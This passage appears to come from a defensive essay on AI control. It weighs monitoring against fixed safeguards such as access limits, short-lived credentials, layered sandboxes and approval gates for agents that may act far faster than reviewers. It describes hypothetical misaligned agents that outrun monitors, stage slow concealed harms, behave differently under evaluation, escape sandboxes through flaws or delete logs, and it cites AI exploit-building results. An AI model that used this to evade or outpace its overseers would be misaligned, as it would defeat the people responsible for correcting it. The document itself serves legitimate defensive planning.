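If the company is equally likely to withdraw access at any point in a token's life, the average exposure is half the maximum. With one-day tokens, even an adversary working at half the expected speed can still finish after the company has withdrawn its access.

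Shortening token lifetimes helps a lot until they are much shorter than the company's response time. If the company takes an hour to withdraw access, tokens that stopped working instantly would raise the threshold only from 9.2 to 10. Short lifetimes also make the agents depend on the system that issues tokens. A company with 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic was running in August 2026, would have to issue 100 five-minute tokens a second, and a five-minute outage would stop every agent.

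A server can avoid the extra exposure by checking every request with the issuing system, as the principle of complete mediation requires. It has to refuse requests when the issuing system doesn't respond, because otherwise an adversary could keep its access by disrupting that system. A company that finds this too slow or fragile could reserve live checks for consequential actions, such as deleting data or changing permissions. When a company withdraws an agent's access, it also has to cancel any scheduled jobs, open connections and further credentials the agent has created, since these may keep working.

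A missing permission is a speed-invariant safeguard only if it was missing before the agent tried to use it. Withdrawing a permission, even instantly, comes too late if the agent has already done the harm.

### Flaws as a race

An access limit also works only if the software that enforces it has no exploitable flaw. In July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). The limit's protection therefore depends on whether the defender can repair a flaw before an adversary finds and exploits it. The patch against the Slammer worm worked however fast the worm spread, but only on machines whose owners had installed it before the worm arrived.

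Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model this race as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when someone discovers or creates it, and leaves when the defender repairs it or an attacker first exploits it. Their example makes four further assumptions:

- Flaws arrive at random, at a constant average rate.
- The defender's repair capacity is fixed.
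- Attackers exploit flaws at a rate proportional to the number still open.
- All flaws matter equally.

At the start, five flaws arrive per unit of time and the defender can repair 2.5. The researchers then have AI speed up either both sides or only the attacker by a factor of four. In both cases, flaws also arrive four times as fast.

| Scenario | Flaws arriving | Repair capacity | Exploited flaws, as published | Minimum implied by the first two columns |
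|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| Both sides four times faster | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| Only the attacker four times faster | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The published results are slightly inconsistent. If five flaws arrive and the defender repairs at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5 for the queue to stay stable, but the paper reports 2.06. The parameters are also illustrative, so the absolute numbers mean little, but the comparison between scenarios is more robust. Exploitation rises fourfold when both sides speed up equally and six- to sevenfold when only the attacker does.

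A defender who keeps pace with the attacker still suffers four times as many successful attacks. The ratio of their speeds has not changed, so the attacker wins the same share of races, but there are now four times as many races in a year.

The result depends on flaws continuing to arrive four times as fast, which is doubtful if AI only helps people find flaws that already exist. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a pool of hidden flaws that programmers keep adding to. Faster discovery drains the pool and causes a temporary surge in discovered flaws, but in the long run nobody can find flaws faster than programmers create them. The defender then has to withstand the surge. A permanent fourfold increase would require programmers to create flaws four times as fast, which could happen if AI greatly increases the amount of new code.

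Faghani also states that the backlog is stable only if usable reports arrive more slowly than the defender can repair the flaws. As with the reviewer's queue, a small increase in speed can make the backlog unstable.

### How fast AI finds and exploits flaws

Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an *exploit*, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausibly three to 13).

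The review found less evidence of a leap in discovery. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use of its models, and the same spending on an earlier model might have uncovered many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily examined program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgments of how severe flaws were, which save human reviewers time.

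A published patch can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows, and it built eight working exploits from each set. The first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes, and the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

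The ability soon spread beyond restricted models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, can also build complete exploits on its own. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested it on the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. GLM-5.3 compromised all six using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack took no more than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. Developing and testing the setup cost over $100,000, after which each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

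Firefox now ships updates weekly. If a repair becomes public a week before users receive it, an attacker who needs 48 hours finishes with five days to spare, and the threshold is 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29. Mozilla would have to get the repair to every user within about seven minutes to stay ahead of an attacker a hundred times as fast as GLM-5.3's quickest attempt. Keeping repairs private until release, as Ament and colleagues recommend, would remove this head start, although AI models are getting better at working out a repair from the finished program.

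### How fast people repair them

Lbath and colleagues compared these demonstrations with public records. The number of newly published flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, but repairs did not speed up. In a sample of 1,417 cases from a program that gives software makers 120 days, the median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

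These medians include only flaws that someone eventually repaired. By November 2026, maintainers had repaired 165 (5%) of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic reported to them directly. They repaired 82 of 87 from a carefully selected set of reports from Google's AI system Big Sleep. The difference is partly due to the kinds of flaws and the age of the reports, but it suggests that unselected reports easily exceed maintainers' capacity. Averages also hide the flaws that stay open longest. Yun and colleagues studied 4,410 flaws in open-source projects and found that very long repair times were far more common than a simple queueing model would predict.

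A patch protects nobody until users install it. Companies have to test patches first and often shut systems down to install them, as Axios notes. In an older study that Lbath and colleagues cite, a patch for ordinary desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that such delays matter more than new flaws, because most attacks that exploit flaws in companies' systems use flaws that are already known.

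So far, real attacks have not sped up as the demonstrations suggest they could. For flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication, the median time until a US government list recorded an attack has been two to five days every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have absorbed the extra flaws, or that attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale. Neither explanation would reassure a company trying to confine a capable agent, because its adversary already has the AI.

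### Less code, and proofs about what remains

Removing software removes its flaws, including undiscovered ones. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which tailoring an operating system's core to its task removed 50% to 85% of the code an attacker could reach. If flaws are spread evenly through that code, removing 85% of it reduces their number by a factor of about 6.7, which offsets a 6.7-fold increase in search speed. Adding three bits to a key would offset a similar increase, and the company cannot make many such cuts before removing code it needs.

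*Memory-safe* programming languages eliminate a whole class of flaws by preventing a program from reading or overwriting memory it should not touch. As Google wrote more of Android in these languages, memory errors fell from 76% of the system's flaws in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues consider this the best-supported of the 15 defenses they graded, although nobody has tested any of the 15 specifically against AI attackers.

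In *formal verification*, engineers write an exact specification of what a program must do, and a proof-checking program confirms that the code meets it for every allowed input. If the specification rules out a harmful action, an adversary will not find an exception however fast it searches, because none exists.

Proofs are most practical for small, critical parts. The developers of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, spent roughly 20 person-years on the original proof and the methods behind it. AI may reduce that effort. One vendor reported using AI to help prove that 239 functions in 123 software libraries could not crash on inputs up to a fixed size. Lbath and colleagues rate this as weak evidence. The guarantee is also modest, since a function that never crashes can still reveal a password.

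A proof shows only that a system meets its stated specification under certain assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, worked correctly. Suppose a company proves that its permission checker grants a request only if the access table allows it. The proof would still hold after an engineer saved the maintenance key on the test server, because the table would then allow the path to the database. It would also hold if the specification let servers accept a withdrawn token until it expired, or didn't cover changes between check and use. The proof also wouldn't prevent an agent from misusing permissions its job requires. In cryptography, a proof may assume that a mathematical problem is hard to solve, which is why the lattice results matter.

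The specification therefore has to cover timing. A useful specification for the payment program would state that, at the moment of payment, the account it pays is the one the reviewer approved.

### Automatic repair

Another option is to repair flaws as fast as AI can find them. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a "self-healing network", in which organizations would use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor. Early results are promising where the defender controls the code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview.

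The quality of automatic repairs varies. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one program that combined AI with human review, while an AI model working alone introduced new flaws on a benchmark. In an earlier study of 4,080 security repairs made by people, about 7% did not fully remove the flaw.

Automatic repair raises the v at which the defender loses, but the outcome still depends on the defender's speed relative to the attacker's, and in Yun and colleagues' model a defender who only keeps pace still suffers more attacks. Automatic repair also requires an agent with permission to change the software that confines other agents. If that agent is misaligned, it can weaken any safeguard whose code it maintains, so its patches need review before deployment, which is slow.

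### Several independent barriers

A company can also use several barriers so that an adversary needs more than one flaw to get through. Firefox runs the code that displays web pages inside a sandbox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an attacker who wants full control has to combine a sandbox escape with a separate exploit. Anthropic found that this layered defense would have stopped the Firefox exploits that an earlier Claude model built.

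The table is for a hypothetical adversary that, at v = 1, has a 1% chance of finding a way through any one barrier in a year. The adversary works on all the barriers at once, its success rate against each is proportional to v, and nobody repairs anything during the year.

| Speed factor v | Gets through one barrier | Gets through two | Gets through three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
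| 10 | 9.5% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The third barrier makes a breach a hundred times less likely at v = 1, but it cuts the risk by less than half at v = 100. Extra barriers help most when each one is already likely to hold, so they work better with small, proven components than with large programs that have many undiscovered flaws.

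The table also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three AI-written versions of the same program gave only 43% of the benefit that independent versions would have given. Barriers that share an operating system, an administrator or a signing key can fail together.

Repairing flaws adds protection because an adversary needs a way through every barrier at the same time. GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions combined two flaws, one revealed by a public repair and one unpublished. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October. Anyone attempting the same attack now has to find another unrepaired flaw to use in its place before the other one is closed too.

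## How reliance on monitors should change when the agent is faster

A company that gives an AI agent real work has to decide which harms to block in advance and which to leave to a monitor. The argument for relying less on monitors as agents get faster has four premises:

1. A misaligned agent may act far faster than its reviewers.
2. Past a certain speed, detection and response cannot prevent quick harms.
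3. Some other safeguards keep their strength at that speed.
4. Their cost is acceptable for the harms that matter most.

If all four are true, protection against quick, irreversible harm should not depend on after-the-fact monitoring, in which an action takes effect before anyone judges it. This does not apply to harms that are slow or that the company can undo.

### Will agents be that much faster?

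An agent may spend much of its time waiting for things that a faster model would not speed up, such as deliveries, the growth of laboratory cultures, and responses from a supplier's server. Language models also write more slowly than ordinary software.

Let F be the time that outside processes take, and A the time the agent needs for its own steps at v = 1. If only the agent's own steps speed up, then

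time to harm = F + A/v.

Suppose a harmful task takes an hour, and outside systems account for 15 minutes of it. An agent whose own steps are ten times as fast finishes in 19.5 minutes, so it is only about three times as fast overall. No improvement in the model could make the agent more than four times as fast overall.

This objection is strong for harms that need a factory or a laboratory, but weak for harms inside a computer system. An agent might spend four minutes writing a program that deletes a database in three seconds. If nothing looks suspicious until the program runs, the defender has three seconds to respond. If several routes lead to the same harm, the agent can also choose the one with the least waiting.

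Government agencies already treat the speed of agents as a practical problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from allied countries, warns that agents "can outpace human monitoring capability". Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports a similar warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

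Real attacks also provide evidence. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency, covers programs that direct AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. By November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these programs, which it says make intrusions faster and more numerous. The alert gives no timings. People chose the targets, so the incidents are evidence about agents' speed, not about misalignment.

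### Must the response come too late?

For a quick harm, the second premise follows from arithmetic, because the response fails once v exceeds the time left at first detection divided by the time needed to respond.

But many serious harms are slow. A misaligned agent could put small errors into months of research, or divert a few dollars from each of thousands of invoices. Acting faster would gain it nothing and might expose it. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, reports that today's attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, and CISA advises defenders to look for the bursts of activity they produce. Hugging Face concluded from the July intrusion that AI tools make patient, multi-stage campaigns cheaper and let them run at machine speed.

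A higher v changes little against a patient agent, because the outcome depends on whether anyone notices what the agent is doing. The conclusion therefore applies less to patient agents, but this is also a reason to combine the two kinds of safeguard. If speed-invariant safeguards block every quick route to a harm, an agent that still aims at it has to take a slow route, where a monitor has time to be useful. A company that relies on monitors alone leaves the quick routes open, so a fast agent has no need to be patient.

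### Do the alternatives hold, and can a company afford them?

Every fixed safeguard has limits:

- An access limit cannot block harm that the agent can do with permissions its job requires.
- A signature check verifies who signed something, not whether it is safe.
- A rate limit allows small losses, which a patient adversary can add up.
- A waiting period achieves nothing unless someone examines the request and can cancel it.
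- Blocking review is only as good as the reviewer's attention.
- All of them run on software that may contain hidden time limits and undiscovered flaws.

The third premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. Speed alone does not defeat a well-built fixed safeguard, although a cleverer adversary might. Most of the weaknesses of fixed safeguards are no reason to prefer monitors, which also run on imperfect software and depend on somebody's attention.

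It is harder to say in general how much access limits reduce the work an agent completes. The strictest designs reduce the number of tasks some agents complete by half or more, although the reduction is smaller for newer models. But if only a few of an agent's actions can cause quick, irreversible harm, a company can restrict only those actions.

In some jobs, such as trading shares or operating a power grid, almost any command an agent gives can do lasting damage, and asking for approval each time would defeat the purpose of using the agent. The fourth premise may then fail, and the company has to accept a slower agent, a greater risk, or no agent. ASD and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC as advising that an agent whose actions an organization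 cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

### The case for prevention first

Marcus Hutchins argues in his MalwareTech essay that the people who respond to alerts should be a company's last line of defense. Many companies use them as a substitute for secure systems and turn on every possible alert, which creates a backlog that gives intruders all the time they need. Hutchins would rather remove the routes an intruder could take, so it no longer matters who is faster. Each attack that fixed defenses stop also gives responders more time to deal with the rest.

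Prevention can make detection more useful too. One of his examples is Credential Guard, a Windows feature that moves stored credentials into a protected part of the machine. An intruder's attempt to copy them can still raise an alert, but the intruder gets nothing of value, so the defender no longer has to respond before stolen credentials are used.

Hutchins recommends looking for the remaining routes with exercises that assume a break-in has already happened. Testers start with an employee's computer or password and try to reach whatever a real intruder would want. The aim is for fixed defenses or automatic rules to stop them, rather than the security team alone. The exercise suits AI agents well because an agent starts inside the company with a working account, so testers can start with the agent's permissions.

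His argument about cost does not apply to agents in the same way. He estimates that each successful takeover in the British test of Claude Mythos Preview cost $8,000 to $42,000 in computing, and points out that criminals could hire several people for that. flyingpenguin replies that criminals could not buy access to that model at any price, and that much cheaper open models are the relevant comparison. Neither price would hold back a misaligned agent, because the company that runs it is already paying for the computing.

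flyingpenguin still accepts Hutchins's advice, because basic defenses assume the risk is real and so work whichever side is right about how common AI attacks are.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, reaches a similar conclusion. According to Zorz, he argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only automated scans. Agents have the capacity to examine every old web address and forgotten program a company has. Roth therefore calls for "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to the capabilities people need for their jobs.

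### The case for faster automated defense

If prevention fails because an agent finds an unknown flaw or misuses a permission its job requires, response may be the only protection left, and responding within seconds rather than hours can prevent losses. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face advised using AI in defense to keep pace. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents joint work with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to improve threat detection and harden their systems. Hardening is a form of prevention, so supporters of AI defense and supporters of prevention agree more than they appear to.

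The comparison with breakout times showed that slow containment can cancel out the benefit of faster analysis. A slow decision can do the same. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political.

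Suppose an alert takes five seconds, the decision an hour, and disconnecting the system five minutes. If managers agreed in advance that certain alerts justify disconnection, the response time would fall from about 65 minutes to about five, and the company could withstand an agent nearly 13 times as fast as it could before. CISA recommends a version of this in which organizations name the people who may carry out containment actions that managers have already approved and staff have tested.

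A company can go further and let an AI system disconnect machines by itself, but that system is then another agent with powerful permissions. ASD (2026) encourages organizations to use AI in their defenses, but recommends starting with low-risk uses, limiting permissions, and keeping human approval for high-impact actions. A defensive agent that has to wait for approval loses its speed when the company most needs it. One solution is to let the agent act without approval, but only to take protective actions that a person can reverse, such as disconnecting a machine or suspending an account.

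Even an automatic response can come too late. One that took ten seconds would not have prevented the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

### What government agencies advise

The most detailed advice for ordinary organizations is the guidance that ASD and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May 2026. It recommends human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, such as resetting a system, opening an outgoing network connection or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs should wait until a person has approved them.

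The guidance recommends that organizations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but not by how quickly they cause harm. Corrupting a database over a month and deleting it in nine seconds could have the same impact, likelihood and reversibility, but a monitor has a chance of preventing only the slow version. Organizations that follow the guidance should therefore also estimate how long each harm would take.

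In August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice for organizations that give agents a lot of autonomy. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) describes three levels of human involvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each action before it occurs, which is a form of blocking review. With a human *on* the loop, a person watches and can intervene, so the safeguard is speed-dependent. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody reviews the agent's work. The choice depends on the consequences of unexpected behavior, and the NCSC recommends combining human oversight with technical controls for higher-risk uses.

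Much of the NCSC's advice is about fixed limits. Agents should always run in a sandbox, with network access denied by default and credentials that last for the shortest practical time. Its four levels of network restriction range from unrestricted access to no outside connection, where the AI model runs on the organization's own machines. Because an agent might find a flaw in its sandbox, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation. It also warns against relying on written instructions alone, since an agent may lose track of them when it condenses its record of a long task.

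Other parts of the advice would shorten the response time. An organization should always be able to "pull the plug" on its agents, which may mean cutting their network access and their connection to the underlying model, as well as stopping the program. It may also want to run early experiments only during office hours, and extend them to nights and weekends once its controls have proved effective. If a company can stop an agent in ten minutes during the day, but nobody looks at alerts between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., an incident that starts at 6 p.m. runs for 14 hours and ten minutes. In that time the agent can do as much as an agent 85 times faster could do in ten minutes.

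The US government's main contribution is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general.) *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the sandboxes in which companies test AI models. The NIST guidance covers incidents in which an agent compromises its operator's restrictions by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. This includes incidents caused by misaligned agents, whereas CISA's November alert concerns people who use agents to attack others.

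The document lists ten voluntary practices in the order an organization would need them, with technical controls first and monitoring third. Checking and securing the monitors is a separate practice. After an incident, the organization should verify and strengthen its containment before letting agents resume work.

These documents all combine technical limits with monitoring, and none treats monitoring as sufficient. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the same agencies wrote them. The NCSC expects its advice to change as the evidence develops. The documents are a good guide to what experienced defenders recommend, but they don't report tests of those recommendations.

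### An allocation for one agent

A hypothetical small software company has one agent and a response time of ten minutes. The agent can read files, edit a draft of the product manual, release new versions of the company's software, delete data and send payments. For each power, the company estimates how long the agent would need, after the first detectable sign, to cause irreversible harm.

- **Reading files.** The agent needs 50 minutes to find the customer list, collect it and send it to an outsider.
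- **Editing a draft.** The company keeps old versions for 30 days, and the agent cannot delete them. The harm becomes permanent only when the last good version expires.
- **Releasing software.** The agent needs 20 minutes to prepare a release, and the distribution system needs another five to deliver it to customers. A faster agent shortens only the 20 minutes.
- **Deleting data.** One command deletes the records and their backups in nine seconds.
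- **Sending payments.** The agent needs two minutes to prepare and send a payment, which the bank then cannot recall.

The formula F + A/v gives the time to irreversible harm at each speed.

| Power | v = 1 | v = 10 | v = 100 | Highest v at which a ten-minute response works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Editing a draft | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | no limit |
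| Releasing software | 25 minutes | 7 minutes | 5 minutes 12 seconds | 4 |
| Deleting data | 9 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 0.015 |
| Sending payments | 2 minutes | 12 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 0.2 |

At v = 1, a monitor can protect the customer list, the manual and the software releases. At v = 10 and v = 100, it can protect only the manual. The company therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of v, because it would use the same plan for an agent ten times as fast as for one a hundred times as fast. Deletion and payments need another safeguard even at v = 1.

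| Power | Safeguard | Result at v = 10 and v = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Access only to files the current task needs, and connections only to named services | The agent cannot reach the customer list unless a task needs it |
| Editing a draft | Monitoring, with a weekly check of the manual | Someone has 30 days to restore a good version |
| Releasing software | A reviewer approves the exact version before release | Nothing reaches customers without approval |
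| Deleting data | The agent can only mark records as deleted, and a separate account removes them after 30 days | Someone has 30 days to restore the records |
| Sending payments | A limit of $2,000 a day, beyond which a reviewer has to approve | The agent can misdirect at most $2,000 in a day without approval |

The payment limit allows a small loss so that fewer payments need approval. If a typical payment is $200, an agent without a limit could misdirect $1,000 in ten minutes at v = 1 and $100,000 at v = 100. At v = 100, the daily limit caps the loss at $2,000, or $4,000 if the ten minutes span midnight and the agent gets a second day's allowance.

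For software releases, a quicker response is a viable alternative to approval. Delivery takes five minutes however fast the agent is, so a company that could respond within five minutes would be in time at every v. But at v = 100 it would have only 12 seconds to spare and would have to recognize a bad release immediately, so review before release is safer. Because a reviewer may approve a bad version, the company could also limit the damage by sending each release to 1% of its customers for the first day.

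The amount of reviewer time the plan requires depends on how often the agent needs approval. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions on an ordinary day and a reviewer checks three of them, one release and two payments above the limit. If each review takes five minutes and the workload grows in proportion to v, reviews take 15 minutes a day at v = 1, two and a half hours at v = 10, and 25 hours at v = 100. At v = 100, the company needs at least four reviewers working eight-hour days, or it has to cap the number of requests. With a cap, a faster agent no longer means faster releases, although actions that don't need review can still speed up.

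The table treats the powers separately, but as with the earlier coding agent, software the agent releases may be able to do things the agent cannot do directly. The company should therefore also restrict what the released software can do.

The company should also test whether it can undo the actions it has classed as reversible. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. An organization that had classed waiting-list changes as ordinary edits would have put them in the wrong row.

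### What monitoring is still for

**Slow harms.** A monitor has many chances to catch a harm that takes months, but only one to catch a nine-second deletion. If a weekly check has a 20% chance of detecting diverted money, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten checks detects it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In those ten weeks, an agent could misdirect $140,000 without exceeding the example's payment limit, so the company would also need a better check or a monthly limit.

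ASD and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes control of a minor tool the agent uses and, through it, misuses the agent's legitimate permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action, and this delays detection. A misaligned agent could leave similar logs without any attacker.

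To catch this, a monitor has to judge whether an action makes sense for the task. ASD recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs and using several independent monitoring systems. The logs need protection too. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an agent with permission to install updates also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and CISA recommends keeping logs on a separate system that defenders protect from tampering.

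**Faults in other safeguards.** If an agent does something that the company's list of permissions rules out, either the list or the software that enforces it is wrong. A monitor may detect this too late to prevent the first harm, but the company can then repair the fault before it causes another.

The company could look for the fault itself by running a harmless test every night that uses the agent's account to attempt each forbidden action. In the earlier example of the maintenance key left on a test server, such a test could have revealed the open path within a day, probably before any agent looked for it. Turner reports that the NCSC also recommends regular checks of the sandbox's configuration.

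ASD's guidance warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation. Records of ordinary work can therefore reveal tendencies that tests miss, such as searching for credentials when a task gets stuck. The guidance recommends widening an agent's access gradually, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw its autonomy.

A clean record is better evidence of how an agent will use its existing powers than of how it will use new ones. An agent that has only edited drafts has had no opportunity to misdirect a payment, and a misaligned agent waiting for a better opportunity would also have a clean record. The company should therefore set up the fixed safeguard for a new power before granting that power, even if the agent has never caused trouble.

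The company can also use monitoring records to measure how much faster the agent has become, because they include the time each step takes. If a model upgrade cuts the time to prepare a payment from two minutes to 12 seconds, the agent has reached v = 10 for payments. The company can then recalculate its table and check whether any power it relied on monitoring to control now needs a different safeguard.
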